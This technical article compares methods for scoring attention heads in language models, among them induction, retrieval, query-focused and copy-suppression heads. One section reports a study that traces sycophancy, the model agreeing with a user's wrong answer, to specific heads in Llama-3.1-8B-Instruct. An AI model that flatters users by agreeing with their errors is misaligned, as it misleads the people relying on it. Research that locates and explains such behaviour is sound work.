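Many studies skip the copying score. Crosbie and Shutova defend this by arguing that high prefix-matching scores are specific to induction heads, while less relevant heads often have high copying scores. The OPT-66B results support their argument, because prefix matching selects far fewer heads than copying does. Olsson and colleagues also found that heads with positive prefix-matching scores are more likely to copy, especially those with the highest scores. Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge that their score is a proxy and that confirming a true induction head requires examining its mechanism.

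But the shortcut can pick up heads that do the reverse of copying. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads with high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores. These heads attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, then lower that token's logit. Judged by attention alone, they look like strong induction heads. Switching off a set that included them would remove some heads that help with repetition and some that hinder it, so the effects could partly cancel.

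*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traced the training examples that strengthen induction heads, offers less direct evidence. It identified those examples less well when it used a measure based only on prefix matching instead of a measure of the whole head.

Both scores take little compute because the same kind of short run supplies the attention weights and the head outputs. *The Readout Shortcut* multiplies the two scores. Attention weights are never negative, so a head that matches and then suppresses gets a negative product and falls to the bottom of the ranking. The product alone doesn't show why a head scored low, so the separate scores are worth reporting too.

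### Ten heads that might have been induction heads

*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows what the two-part test can settle about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly until the user stated a wrong opinion. In the run with the opinion, they replaced the output of one head at a time with that head's output from the run without it. They then looked at the first half of the network and used the name "opinion heads" for the ten heads whose replacement best restored the right answer.

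Induction was an obvious alternative explanation. The user's message contained a sentence such as "I believe the answer is (B)", and the researchers began the model's reply with "I believe the answer is (". An induction head at the end of that prompt would attend to the "B" in the user's sentence and promote it, whatever the sentence meant.

The researchers therefore scored all 1,024 heads on 30 random sequences, each made of a start token and 50 tokens repeated once. For copying, they measured how much each head's output favoured the correct next token over 512 random tokens that did not appear in the sequence, and expressed the difference in standard deviations. They counted a head as an induction head if it exceeded the 95th percentile on both scores, and seven heads did. None of the seven was an opinion head, and all ten opinion heads had copying scores near zero.

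A 95th-percentile cut-off selects about 51 of the 1,024 heads on each score, however low the scores are. If the two scores were unrelated, two or three heads would exceed both cut-offs by chance. Seven heads exceed both, but seven isn't a count of all the induction heads in the model. Olsson and colleagues' definition requires only that a head raise the attended token's logit, and a head can do that without being in the top 5%. The opinion heads' near-zero scores are therefore better evidence that they aren't induction heads than their absence from the seven is.

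These copying scores also don't show that the opinion heads never copy. Chen and colleagues measured the logit of the token that should come next, so a head that attends to a different token and copies that one would score near zero too. The random sequences also had no chat template, unlike the prompts the researchers had used to find the heads.

Two further experiments test more directly whether these heads copy tokens. In one, the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, for example replacing "hydrogen" with "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars". Eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same as before, which is hard to explain if they copy tokens. In the other, the researchers moved a head's output into an unrelated trivia question. Moving an opinion head's output raised the probability of the original question's wrong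 answer only about a fifth as much as moving the output of a later head that retrieves answers. The researchers conclude that opinion heads mainly carry a reference to the user's preferred answer, which later heads resolve.

### Heads that copy whole words

The description experiment was necessary because a head that copies meanings can score near zero on random tokens. A random string has no multi-token words for such a head to copy. Finding Feucht and colleagues' concept-copying heads, which attend to the last token of a word and copy the meaning of the whole word, therefore requires a different test.

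Their test begins with a string of random tokens followed by a name or phrase of several tokens. With "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing", the prompt would contain the random string, the whole word, the random string again, and then "w". A second version replaces everything in the first half with other tokens, so the model has nothing to copy. The researchers took one head's output at the last random token before the final "w" in the first version and inserted it at the same position in the second. They then measured how much this raised the probability of "ax".

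The choice of "ax" separates the two kinds of head. At the position of the intervention, the next token is "w", so a head that copies one token at a time would promote "w". A head that makes "ax" more likely one step later is probably carrying the whole word. To find token-copying heads, the researchers replaced the word with random tokens and measured the probability of the next one. They also checked whether any head carried several random tokens at once. Some did, but the largest effects were at most a third as large as those for real names and phrases.

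These scores come from interventions, so they also provide a check on prefix matching. In Llama-2-7B, the correlation between a head's prefix-matching score and its effect on copying the next random token was 0.63. Prefix matching therefore accounts for about 40% of the variation in that effect. For concept copying, attention to the last token of the word had a correlation of 0.44 with the effect. (The researchers multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position, which reduces the influence of attention sinks.)

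A typical prefix-matching cut-off of 0.3 would exclude many concept-copying heads. Head 13.23 of Llama-2-7B is one of the strongest, and it scores only about 0.20, which is high for that group. Concept-copying and token-copying heads overlap a little. Head 11.2 ranks third for copying tokens and also attends to the ends of words, so the researchers suggest that some heads copy the next "thing", whether a token or a word.

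Another experiment supports the idea that concept-copying heads carry meaning. The researchers took the outputs of the top 80 concept-copying heads from a prompt for translating a word from Spanish to Italian and inserted them into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then tended to translate the Spanish word into Chinese. For example, when the Spanish word meant "child", the model output the Chinese word for "child".

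Olsson and colleagues' translation head seems to contradict this division, since it matched prefixes on random tokens and also helped translate. They describe another head that scored 0.94 for prefix matching and could also follow an abstract pattern. In lists where, for example, a month and an animal always had the label 0, it put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. But Olsson and colleagues picked a few heads because they were interesting, while Feucht and colleagues ranked every head in four models and found little overlap among the top-ranked heads. Both results can hold if most heads specialise and a few do not. A high score on random tokens then shows that a head can repeat tokens, but not what else it does.

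Feucht and colleagues studied only base models, so anyone using an instruction-tuned model has to rerun the concept test. The test is most useful when answers may paraphrase the document. When answers repeat a code or number exactly, random tokens match the task more closely, but the high-scoring heads still may not be the ones the model uses. *The Readout Shortcut* compared the 20 heads with the highest combined induction scores to the 20 that ranked highest in an activation-patching test on arithmetic, where the model has to carry a number from its reasoning into its answer. The two lists shared seven heads in a Gemma model, five in a Llama model, and only two in a Qwen model with 336 heads, where chance alone would produce about one.

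## Finding retrieval heads by where they attend

A more direct way to find the heads a model uses on a document is to run a needle test and record where each head attends while the model answers. The usual starting point is Wu and colleagues' retrieval score, which measures how often a head attends to the same token the model is writing. Later detectors measure attention at different positions or define a hit differently, and they often select different heads.

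### Scoring a ten-token needle

At each step of the answer, the experimenter finds the token that the head attends to most. The head gets credit if this token lies in the needle and is the same as the token the model generates. The retrieval score of head $h$ is

$$\frac{|g_h|}{|k|}$$

where $k$ is the needle and $g_h$ is the set of needle tokens for which the head got credit.

Suppose the needle is "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day", each word is one token, and the model repeats it exactly. The attention in this example is invented.

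| Generated token | Token the head attends to most | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| eat | "eat" in the needle | Yes |
| a | "a" in the needle | Yes |
| sandwich | "sandwich" in the needle | Yes |
| in | Start-of-sequence token | No |
| Dolores | "Dolores" in the needle | Yes |
| Park | "Park" in the needle | Yes |
| on | "Park" in the needle | No |
| a | "a" in the surrounding text | No |
| sunny | "sunny" in the needle | Yes |
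| day | "day" in the needle | Yes |

The head gets credit for seven of ten tokens, so its score is 0.7. For the other three, it attends most to an attention sink, the wrong needle token, and the right word outside the needle. An attention weight of 0.05 counts as much as 0.9, as long as no other token gets more.

The word "a" occurs twice in this needle, and the definition doesn't specify how to count it. If $g_h$ contains only distinct tokens, a head that copies the whole needle scores 0.9. Counting each step separately avoids the problem.

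The model's phrasing also limits the score. In the full needle, ten more words about the best thing to do in San Francisco come before these ten. If $k$ is the whole 20-word sentence and the model answers with only the last ten words, even a perfect head scores 0.5. Rewording lowers the score too. Wu and colleagues give "eat a sandwich at Dolores Park" as a correct answer, but no head can get credit for "at", which isn't in the needle. Instruction-tuned models often answer briefly or in their own words, so their heads may score lower than a base model's even if they work the same way. Recording how many needle tokens the model wrote would show whether this has happened.

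An induction head can score almost as high as a perfect retrieval head, because it can earn up to nine of the ten credits by continuing the repeated phrase after "eat". Wu and colleagues deny that they merely rediscovered induction heads, arguing that they studied models of 6 to 34 billion parameters answering questions without examples, while Olsson and colleagues studied in-context learning in models below 1 billion. Olsson and colleagues also examined heads in a 13-billion-parameter model, however. These differences between the experiments don't show that the two scores select different heads.

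Scoring the first needle token separately, after a neutral opening, would help tell the two kinds of head apart. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) uses a version of the score that makes this easy, because it gives each head a 1 or a 0 at every generation step instead of averaging over the needle.

### Six hundred trials and a cut-off of 0.1

Wu and colleagues wrote three needles, each with its own question and an unrelated text to hide it in, and checked by hand that the model couldn't answer from memory. They tested each needle at 20 text lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens and, for each length, at ten depths from the start of the text to the end, for a total of 600 trials per model. The model always generated its most probable next token. They called a head a retrieval head if its average score over the trials exceeded 0.1.

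The ranking of the top heads in Llama-2-7B-80K, a version of Llama 2 trained further on long texts, changed in the early trials and then mostly settled. In Mistral-7B, using 100 needles instead of ten didn't change the result. The instructions for the researchers' code, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Retrieval Head* (2024), therefore offer a shortcut that stops at 5,000 tokens. *From Interpretability to Performance* (Ma and Okazaki, 2026) used this shortcut on instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and finding and disabling the heads took at most two hours on one graphics card.

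According to the instructions, a few samples can find some of the *strongest* heads. Heads that score close to 0.1 need more trials, because a small change in their average can move them across the cut-off. A run that stops at 5,000 tokens also doesn't test whether a head still finds the needle at 50,000.

Most heads rarely or never copy from the needle. Across the models that Wu and colleagues tested, 45% to 73% of heads scored exactly zero and 25% to 52% scored between 0 and 0.1. Only 3% to 6% scored above 0.1, and 0.1% to 0.8% above 0.5.

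These results are best quoted from the body of the version published at ICLR in 2025, because the summaries don't all agree. The abstract gives the share of retrieval heads as less than 5%, but the range in the body goes up to 6%. A figure caption in Wu and colleagues' 2024 preprint gives the share of heads scoring above 0.5 as less than 5%. The published caption corrects this to less than 1%, but also gives "(2.6 + 0.6)%" as the share of heads in Llama-2-7B-80K that retrieve more than half the time.

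The scores released with the code explain that sum. Ecosyste.ms lists the ten highest for Llama-2-7B-80K, led by head 16.19 at 0.94 and head 11.15 at 0.92. Six of the ten, or 0.6% of the model's 1,024 heads, exceed 0.5. The 2.6% are presumably the heads scoring between 0.1 and 0.5, which would put about 3.2% of heads, or 33, above the 0.1 cut-off.

### Active in every trial, or only in some

Wu and colleagues use activation frequency, the share of trials in which a head copies at least one needle token, to distinguish heads that have the same average score but whose copying is spread differently over the trials. Suppose two heads both score 0.3 over ten trials with a ten-token needle. One copies three tokens in every trial, so its activation frequency is 1. The other copies the whole needle in three trials and nothing in the remaining seven, so its activation frequency is 0.3.

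The 0.1 cut-off has the same ambiguity. Wu and colleagues describe it both as copying in at least 10% of test cases and as retrieving at least 10% of the tokens. Only the second follows from the formula, since a head that copies one token of ten in every trial also averages 0.1.

Twelve heads were active in every trial in Llama-2-7B-80K, and 36 were in Yi-6B-200K. (The Llama count is 13 in the preprint's introduction, but 12 in its abstract, its results and the published version.) Only six Llama heads score above 0.5, so at least six of the 12 always-active heads copy half the needle or less on average. Some heads were active across the whole sentence about San Francisco, while others copied only a phrase such as "eating a sandwich" or "in Dolores Park".

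Activation frequency rises with needle length. If a head has a 10% chance of copying each token, independently of the others, it will be active in 65% of trials with a ten-token needle and 88% with a 20-token needle. Frequencies from different studies are comparable only if the needles have similar lengths.

Wu and colleagues also looked at trials in which the model gave a wrong answer without any interference. When it invented an answer, the retrieval heads mostly attended to the first tokens of the input, which are attention sinks. When it extracted the wrong information, the heads were active but attended to the wrong part of the text. This is consistent with the answer depending on these heads, but also with an earlier layer failing to identify the needle and leaving the heads nothing to match. The attention pattern alone therefore doesn't show where the error began.

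### Scores without a token match

Wu and colleagues' score requires the model to generate an answer token by token. Bayram uses an argmax score, which needs only one pass through the prompt. It is the fraction of trials in which the token with the head's highest attention weight (the argmax) at the answer position lies anywhere in the needle. This score doesn't depend on how the model phrases its answer, but it is looser, because attending to the word "passphrase" counts as much as attending to the code itself.

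Summing the attention on the needle keeps a strong attention sink from hiding a useful head. This total is also less sensitive to rounding than the argmax score. When Bayram compared 8-bit and 16-bit versions of OLMo-2-7B, the two versions' head rankings had a correlation of 0.99 for total attention and 0.90 for the argmax score.

But a head can give the needle some attention without attending to it more than to other text, and a longer needle will receive more. Gema and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the attention that ordinary text of the same length would receive. Suppose a head puts 0.3 of its attention on a ten-token needle and 0.7 on the other 2,000 tokens. Ten ordinary tokens get 0.0035 on average, so the corrected score is 0.2965. With only 40 other tokens, ten of them would get 0.175 and the score would fall to 0.125, so the correction matters mainly for short prompts.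 It doesn't account for a head that always attends more to a certain part of the prompt, which is why the needle's position has to vary.

Bayram also computed a teacher-forced copy score. In teacher forcing, the experimenter adds the correct answer to the prompt and runs the model over the whole text once. The score is the attention from the answer's tokens back to the needle. Every trial then has the same answer steps, even those the model would have failed, so the experimenter doesn't need to filter for correct answers. As with a generated answer, the measurement should begin one position before the first answer token. The drawback is that the model may be processing an answer it would never have written.

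These scores can rank the same two heads in opposite orders. At every answer step, one hypothetical head gives the start token 0.6 of its attention and the correct needle token 0.3. Another gives the correct needle token 0.08, less than that to any other token, and almost nothing to the rest of the needle. On both Wu and colleagues' score and the argmax score, the first head gets 0 and the second gets 1. On total attention, the first gets 0.3 and the second gets 0.08. A cut-off of 0.1 would therefore select only the second head under either of the first two scores, and only the first head under total attention.

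### How far two detectors agree

The lists of heads selected by Bayram's argmax and teacher-forced scores overlapped by only 22% in Qwen2.5-7B and 47% in OLMo-2-7B. These percentages are Jaccard indices, which divide the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. If the two lists are the same length, 22% means that about 36% of the heads on one list are also on the other, and 47% means about 64%.

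Even in Qwen, the agreement is well above chance. The model has 784 heads, and Bayram's main run selected 59. Two lists of 59 heads with a Jaccard index of 22% share about 21 heads, while two random lists would share about four. The detectors clearly pick up something in common, but someone who studied only the heads on one list would miss most of those on the other.

Overlap depends on where the lists are cut off, so comparing the full rankings also helps. In OLMo-2, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.54, where 1 would mean they ranked the heads in the same order. Bayram gives no correlation for Qwen because 86% of its heads scored exactly zero, so most of the ranking is tied.

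The comparison used only 30 samples of 1,024 tokens, so some of the disagreement may be noise. A later run found a Jaccard index of 36% for Mistral-7B and 14% for Qwen2.5-7B, down from 22%. The drop suggests that the overlap depends on the settings. Bayram doesn't report how consistent each detector's results are across fresh samples, which would show how much disagreement to expect from noise alone.

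The choice of detector didn't change the direction of the main effects in Bayram's study of how position encoding affects retrieval. In Mistral, interventions on the heads chosen by the copy score gave cleaner results. A conclusion about retrieval heads as a group can therefore still hold when the detector changes, even if a claim about a particular head does not.

### Attention from the question

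The scores so far measure attention while the model produces its answer. A model can also locate the relevant passage earlier, while it is reading the question. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, score heads at that stage and call the top scorers QRHeads. For a question $q$ and a set of relevant passages $D^*$, the score of head $h$ is

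$$\text{QRscore}_h(q) = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{d \in D^*}\sum_{i \in q}\sum_{j \in d} a_{i,j}$$

where $a_{i,j}$ is the head's attention weight from question token $i$ to passage token $j$. In other words, it is the total attention on the relevant passages, averaged over the question's tokens. If a question has four tokens and they give the passage 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3 of their attention, the score is 0.3. The experimenter then averages over a set of questions.

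Computing this score requires only a label for the passage that contains the answer, so it works with realistic questions whose answers don't repeat the document's wording. Zhang and colleagues used 70 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark on long chat histories, or 128 from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. The question must come after the document, because tokens can't attend to later ones. If a chat prompt puts the question first, every head scores zero.

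A head may attend strongly to a passage whatever the question is, perhaps because the passage comes first. Zhang and colleagues correct for this by running the same prompt with "N/A" in place of the question and subtracting the result. If the passage in the example still gets 0.25 with "N/A", only 0.05 of the 0.3 is due to the question. They describe this step for ranking passages with the selected heads, but their formula for selecting heads doesn't include it. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes the subtraction in the head score, which makes more sense if the aim is to find heads that respond to the question.

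In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Zhang and colleagues' top 32 heads and the top 32 by Wu and colleagues' score share eight heads, compared with about one expected by chance. The top 64 share 32, compared with about four by chance. The lists are again related but far from identical. Some difference is natural, since a head that helps find a passage need not copy its words into the answer.

The two lists also came from different data, so Zhang and colleagues separated the effect of the score from the effect of the prompts. They ranked passages by relevance using the attention of 16 selected heads, and measured ranking quality on BEIR, a collection of search benchmarks.

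| Score used to select heads | Prompts used to select heads | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues' score | Needle test | 43.4 | 27.4 |
| QRscore | Needle test | 46.8 | 30.9 |
| QRscore | Natural Questions | 47.5 | 31.9 |

Most of the improvement on this test came from the new score, and little came from the more realistic prompts. Ranking with all of Llama's heads gave 42.8, so selecting heads by Wu and colleagues' score barely helped. The prompts mattered more on LongMemEval, where Llama's heads found 81.5% of the relevant passages when selected with the old score, 83.4% with the new score on needle prompts, and 85.6% with the new score on LongMemEval questions.

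These tests favour QRscore because they rank passages by the attention they receive from the question, which is also how QRscore selects heads. A head that copies words during the answer could be essential to the model and still be useless for this ranking. Switching the heads off allows a fairer comparison, and there too Zhang and colleagues report a larger effect for their set on a needle test.

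The selection was fairly stable. Three samples of 128 questions each produced a list of 64 heads, and any two lists shared 51 to 53 heads in Llama and 50 to 57 in Qwen. About a fifth of a list can change just because the questions are different. If Bayram's detectors are similarly stable, this noise explains only a small part of their disagreement.

Heads that Zhang and colleagues selected on 32,000-token prompts also worked at 128,000 tokens. On LongMemEval, they did nearly as well as heads selected at the full length (85.2% against 85.6%). The gap was larger on two search datasets, with ranking scores of 63.9 against 67.2. *DySCO* (2026), which strengthens attention to relevant text during generation, uses QRHeads because they worked across many kinds of tasks.

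Measuring attention from the question also works for finding retrieval heads when the needle isn't text. If the answer is visible in a picture, the input has no text token for a head to copy, so *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) looks for heads that attend from the question to the relevant image. Wang, Li and colleagues apply their version of the method to text, images, speech and video. For spoken numbers, they treat the audio tokens from the seconds when the number is spoken as the needle.

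None of these scores measures what a head writes, so a head can score highly by attending to the needle even if it adds nothing useful to the answer. Token matching partly avoids this problem when the answer repeats the needle.

### Learning which heads need the whole text

*DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieval heads by how much the output changes when a head loses access to most of the text. The aim was to save memory. A model normally stores the keys and values of every earlier token, and these can exceed a graphics card's memory when the text is long. Many heads, which the paper calls streaming heads, attend mainly to the first few tokens and the most recent ones. For these heads, the model can discard the keys and values in between.

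To find out which heads can do without the middle, they compute each head's output twice, once with full attention and once with only the first and most recent tokens. They mix the two with a gate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$\text{output} = \alpha \cdot \text{full attention} + (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{streaming attention}$$

All gates start at 1, which leaves the model unchanged. The researchers then hide ten random 32-word passkeys in a long text and have the model repeat them at the end. Training adjusts the gates but not the model's weights. It minimises the squared difference between the gated and original models' final hidden states, measured only on the repeated passkeys, plus 0.05 times the sum of the gates.

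The second term pushes every gate towards zero, so a gate stays high only if lowering it would change the output by more than it would reduce this term. After 2,000 steps, the researchers sorted the gates and kept full attention only in the heads with the highest values. These were 25% of heads in a long-context version of Llama-2-7B and 50% in one of Llama-3-8B, and both models did about as well on a needle test as with full attention in every head.

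This method has the advantage of accounting for the value vectors and everything later layers do with a head's output. A head with modest attention to the passkey can get a high gate if the model's output depends on that head. In a test on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, the gates identified the necessary heads much better than attention patterns did. The attention-based methods in that test came from two other memory-saving systems, FastGen and RazorAttention, so the result is weak evidence about Wu and colleagues' score.

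A high gate means that the model needs a head's access to distant text, but the head may not be copying the needle. It might, for example, carry information about where a passkey begins. A low gate doesn't rule out copying either. If two heads copy the same text, training can close the gate on one of them with little effect on the model's output.

Each set of keys and values also has only one gate. In Llama-3-8B, four query heads share a set, so if one of them needs the whole text, all four keep it. This makes sense for saving memory, because the model has to store the shared keys and values anyway. But it makes individual heads harder to identify, since up to three of every four selected heads may be included only because they share a set with a head that needs the whole text.

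### Why a head count needs its settings

Researchers choose the final set of heads either by setting a threshold on the score or by taking a fixed number of top-scoring heads. The table shows four results for closely related Llama models, which each have 1,024 query heads.

| Source of the selection | Model | Rule | Query heads selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, attention from the question | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Top 16 | 16 |
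| Ma and Okazaki, using Wu and colleagues' score | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | At least 0.1 | 40 |
| Bayram, argmax score | Llama-3.1-8B (base) | Above 0.1 | 47 |
| Xiao and colleagues, learned gates | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, long-context version | Top half of the gates | 512 |

The counts range from 16 to 512 heads, and the models are too similar to explain much of that difference. Zhang and colleagues wanted a small set that ranks passages well, while Xiao and colleagues wanted to save memory without losing accuracy. Neither number is an estimate of how many retrieval heads the model has.

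A threshold can return no heads, which is useful for testing whether a model has any retrieval heads at all, for example early in training. But a threshold is tied to one score and one set of prompts. A threshold of 0.1 means a share of needle tokens in Wu and colleagues' score and a share of trials in Bayram's argmax score. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) uses a threshold in its definition of a retrieval head but does not specify the value there.

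Ma and Okazaki trained models to prefer their normal answers over answers written with the retrieval heads disabled. They tried retrieval-head thresholds of 0.05 and 0.1 on each model and kept whichever gave better results after training, which was 0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.05 for Qwen3-8B. Because the thresholds differ, the counts of 40 heads for Llama and 79 for Qwen don't show that Qwen has twice as many retrieval heads.

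Ma and Okazaki also switched off Qwen's reasoning while scoring its heads. Olmo-3-7B-Think wrote its reasoning before the answer, and they suspect that this made detection less accurate. They warn against comparing Olmo's score distribution directly with those of the other models.

The number of heads found varies even when the threshold stays the same. Bayram repeated the detection on Llama-2-7B with three random seeds and found 42, 36 and 33 heads. The count for OLMo-2-7B ranged from 81 to 95 across runs with different prompt lengths and samples.

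Taking a fixed number of top heads avoids these swings in size, so overlaps are easier to interpret and every intervention removes the same number of heads. But it returns a full list even when no head in the model retrieves anything. A fixed percentage has the same weakness, and the number of heads it selects varies between models. The top 5%, which Wang, Li and colleagues use, is 39 heads in Qwen2.5-7B and 58 in Qwen3-8B.

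Some comparisons need no cut-off. Wang, Li and colleagues added up the positive scores in each of eight models that process text, images, audio and video, and found that fewer than one in ten heads accounted for half the total. Publishing the scores is even better. According to Ecosyste.ms, Wu and colleagues' code saves each head's scores across the trials, so a reader can apply a different threshold, take the top 32 heads, or check how much a head's score varied.

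## Scoring heads by what they write to the output

A score built from attention alone gives the same value to a head that raises the answer's logit and one that attends to the same places but lowers it. It also leaves out the length of the value vectors. An attention weight of 0.3 on a short vector can change the residual stream less than a weight of 0.05 on a long one.

Measuring what a head writes takes little extra work because the output and unembedding matrices are part of the model's weights, and the oldest measure can be computed without a prompt.

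### The eigenvalue test

The eigenvalue test reduces a head's full OV matrix (the product of the embedding, OV and unembedding matrices) to one number. In a copying head, the diagonal entries of this matrix, which give each token's effect on its own logit, are mostly large and positive.

An eigenvector is a vector that a matrix rescales without turning it, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the scaling factor. Here the vector describes a mix of tokens, such as plural nouns. If $\lambda$ is positive, attending to the mix raises the logits of the same tokens in the same proportions. If $\lambda$ is negative, it lowers them. The score is

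$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

which runs from −1 to 1. It is 1 if all the non-zero eigenvalues are positive, and close to 0 for a random matrix, which has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. (Some eigenvalues are complex numbers, but they come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel in the sum.)

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the full matrix has 2.5 billion entries, but the experimenter doesn't have to build it. The product $W_V W_E W_U W_O$, where $W_E$ is the embedding matrix and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix, has the same non-zero eigenvalues and is only as wide as the head's value vectors, often 64 or 128 numbers.

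A high score means that a head copies on average, and it can hide exceptions. In this invented example, the vocabulary has two tokens.

| Token the head attends to | Effect on the logit of "tea" | Effect on the logit of "milk" |
|---|---|---|
| "tea" | +5 | −2 |
| "milk" | +4 | −1 |

The eigenvalues are 3 and 1, so the head gets a perfect score of 1. But when it attends to "milk", it lowers the logit of "milk" and raises that of "tea". The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal entries (here 5 − 1 = 4), so strong copying of some tokens can outweigh the suppression of others. Checking the diagonal as well can reveal this, for instance by counting how many tokens raise their own logit.

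The test is most reliable in small models without feed-forward layers, where Olsson and colleagues found that it agrees with their copying score. The calculation assumes that the head reads a token's raw embedding. In a large model, a head in layer 20 reads a residual stream that 19 earlier layers have added to, and feed-forward layers change it in ways no fixed matrix can describe. The head may copy a token from this processed form but not from the raw embedding. A low score in such a model is therefore weak evidence that a head doesn't copy.

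A partial remedy is to pass each token's embedding through the first feed-forward layer and use the output instead. McDougall and colleagues did this for GPT-2 small and call the result the model's effective embedding. It accounts for only one layer's processing, so it leaves out much of the processing in a model with 36 or 64 layers.

### A copy score for names

Wang and colleagues used a more targeted test on the name-mover heads of GPT-2 small. They took the residual stream at a name's position after the first feed-forward layer, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix, and converted the result into logits. This simulates a head that gives the name all its attention. The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which the name's logit was among the five highest. All three name-mover heads scored above 95%, while the average head scored below 20%.

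GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a random output would put the right name in the top five about once in 10,000 tries. Even a score of a few percent would mean that a head copies some names, but the name movers copy nearly all of them.

The copy score can't show whether a head attends to names in the first place, but Wang and colleagues had separate evidence that their three heads do. They had already found these heads by intervening on the heads' direct effect on the logits, and the heads gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.59. Across 500 samples, the attention weight on a name and the head's push towards that name had a correlation above 0.81.

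The researchers reversed the sign of the OV matrix and repeated the test for heads 10.7 and 11.10, which lower the logit of the name they attend to. These heads had a negative copy score of 98%, compared with 12% for the average head. When they attend to a name, it is nearly always among the five tokens whose logits they lower most.

All the names in these prompts were single tokens. Adapting the test to multi-token names requires deciding which token to look for, because a head that copies a whole word may promote the word's first token while attending to its last.

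### Heads that attend to a word and suppress it

Heads such as 10.7 are the clearest reason not to rely on attention alone. McDougall and colleagues used the effective embedding to test every token in GPT-2's vocabulary and worked out what this head attends to and writes.

In a calculation of what the head writes when it attends to a given token, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most for 84.70% of the vocabulary. In ordinary web text, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of the cases in which the head attended strongly.

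To find out what the head attends to, they used a token's unembedding vector as the query, which represents a model that already predicts that token. They then compared the query with the key of every token in the vocabulary, and for 95.72% of tokens the best match was the token itself. The match was much weaker when the query was the token's effective embedding. The head therefore attends to earlier copies of the word that the model is about to output, rather than simply to repeats of the current token.

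In the sentence "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess passwords", the layers before the head wrongly predict a second "Adobe" after "easy-to-guess". The head attends to the earlier "Adobe" and lowers the logit for "Adobe", which makes "passwords" more likely. McDougall and colleagues checked a sample from the 5% of predictions that benefited most from the head. In 80% of the sample, earlier layers predicted a word from the text, and the head attended to that word and suppressed it.

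To measure how much of the head's effect copy suppression explains, the researchers tested a stripped-down version of the head. They kept only the part of its output that lowers the logit of the attended token, and only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. They replaced the rest with an average. This version reproduced 76.9% of the full head's direct effect on the model's predictions. With only the output restriction, the figure was 81.1%, and with only the token restriction it was 95.2%.

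A copy-suppression head could score very high on Wu and colleagues' retrieval score, which ignores what a head writes. Suppose earlier heads have already copied "Dolores" from the needle and the model is about to output it. The copy-suppression head would then attend to "Dolores" in the needle and make the word less likely. If the model outputs the word anyway, the head gets full credit for retrieving it. The model could plausibly do so, because the negative heads in GPT-2 small are too weak to change the model's first choice in sentences about Mary and John.

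Head 10.7 is also one of the suppressing heads that can look like induction heads when scored by prefix matching. On repeated random tokens, it suppresses the correct next token more strongly than any other head in GPT-2 small.

It is unclear how common these heads are in current chat models. McDougall and colleagues ran the attention test on every head in GPT-2 Medium. Two heads stood out, and both were among the three that most strongly opposed the right name. They also found weaker copy suppression in the Pythia models. None of these models is instruction-tuned, but checking the sign of a head's write takes almost no compute, so there is little reason to leave it out.

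### Logit-Contribution Scoring

Gema and colleagues developed Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS), which measures what each head writes to the output while a model answers a question. They designed it for questions whose answers a model can't find by matching words, and tested it on six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 families.

At answer step $t$, the model produces the correct token $y_t$. For each earlier position $j$, the score starts from the head's direct logit contribution:

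$$\phi_{t,j} = \alpha_{t,j}\, u_{y_t}^{\top} W_O v_j$$

This is the attention weight multiplied by how strongly the head would push towards the answer if it attended only to that position. Olsson and colleagues had used nearly the same calculation to show which earlier tokens contributed to a prediction. LOCOS adds a comparison between the needle and the rest of the text. For a needle of $n$ tokens and a total of $N$ positions, the two sides are

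$$\Phi_t^{+} = \sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_{t,j} \qquad \Phi_t^{-} = \frac{n}{N-n} \sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_{t,j}$$

The fraction scales the second sum down to what $n$ ordinary tokens contribute on average. If a head promotes common names from every position, the two terms are about equal and their difference is close to zero.

The final score is the average of $\Phi_t^{+} - \Phi_t^{-}$ over all answer steps in the trials that the model answered correctly. A trial with three answer steps therefore counts three times as much as a trial with one.

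Gema and colleagues illustrate the calculation with hypothetical numbers for head 16.1 of Qwen3-8B. A 12-token needle in a 3,000-token context mentions Kiasma, a museum in Helsinki, and the answer is "Yuki". The head gives "Kiasma" an attention weight of only 0.08, but this adds 1.3 to the logit of "Yuki". If the head put all its attention on "Kiasma", it would add about 16.

The 12 needle tokens contribute 4.7 in total. The other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3, which scales down to 0.23 for 12 tokens (12/2,988 × 58.3), so the difference for this step is 4.47. Another head might give "Kiasma" an attention weight of 0.30 but write nothing in the direction of "Yuki". It would score higher than the first head on attention but get a LOCOS score near zero.

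In the example, before scaling, the ordinary text contributes more than 12 times as much to "Yuki" as the needle does. LOCOS measures whether a needle token contributes more than an ordinary token, so a head can score high even if most of its total contribution comes from the ordinary text. Recording both unscaled sums would reveal such heads.

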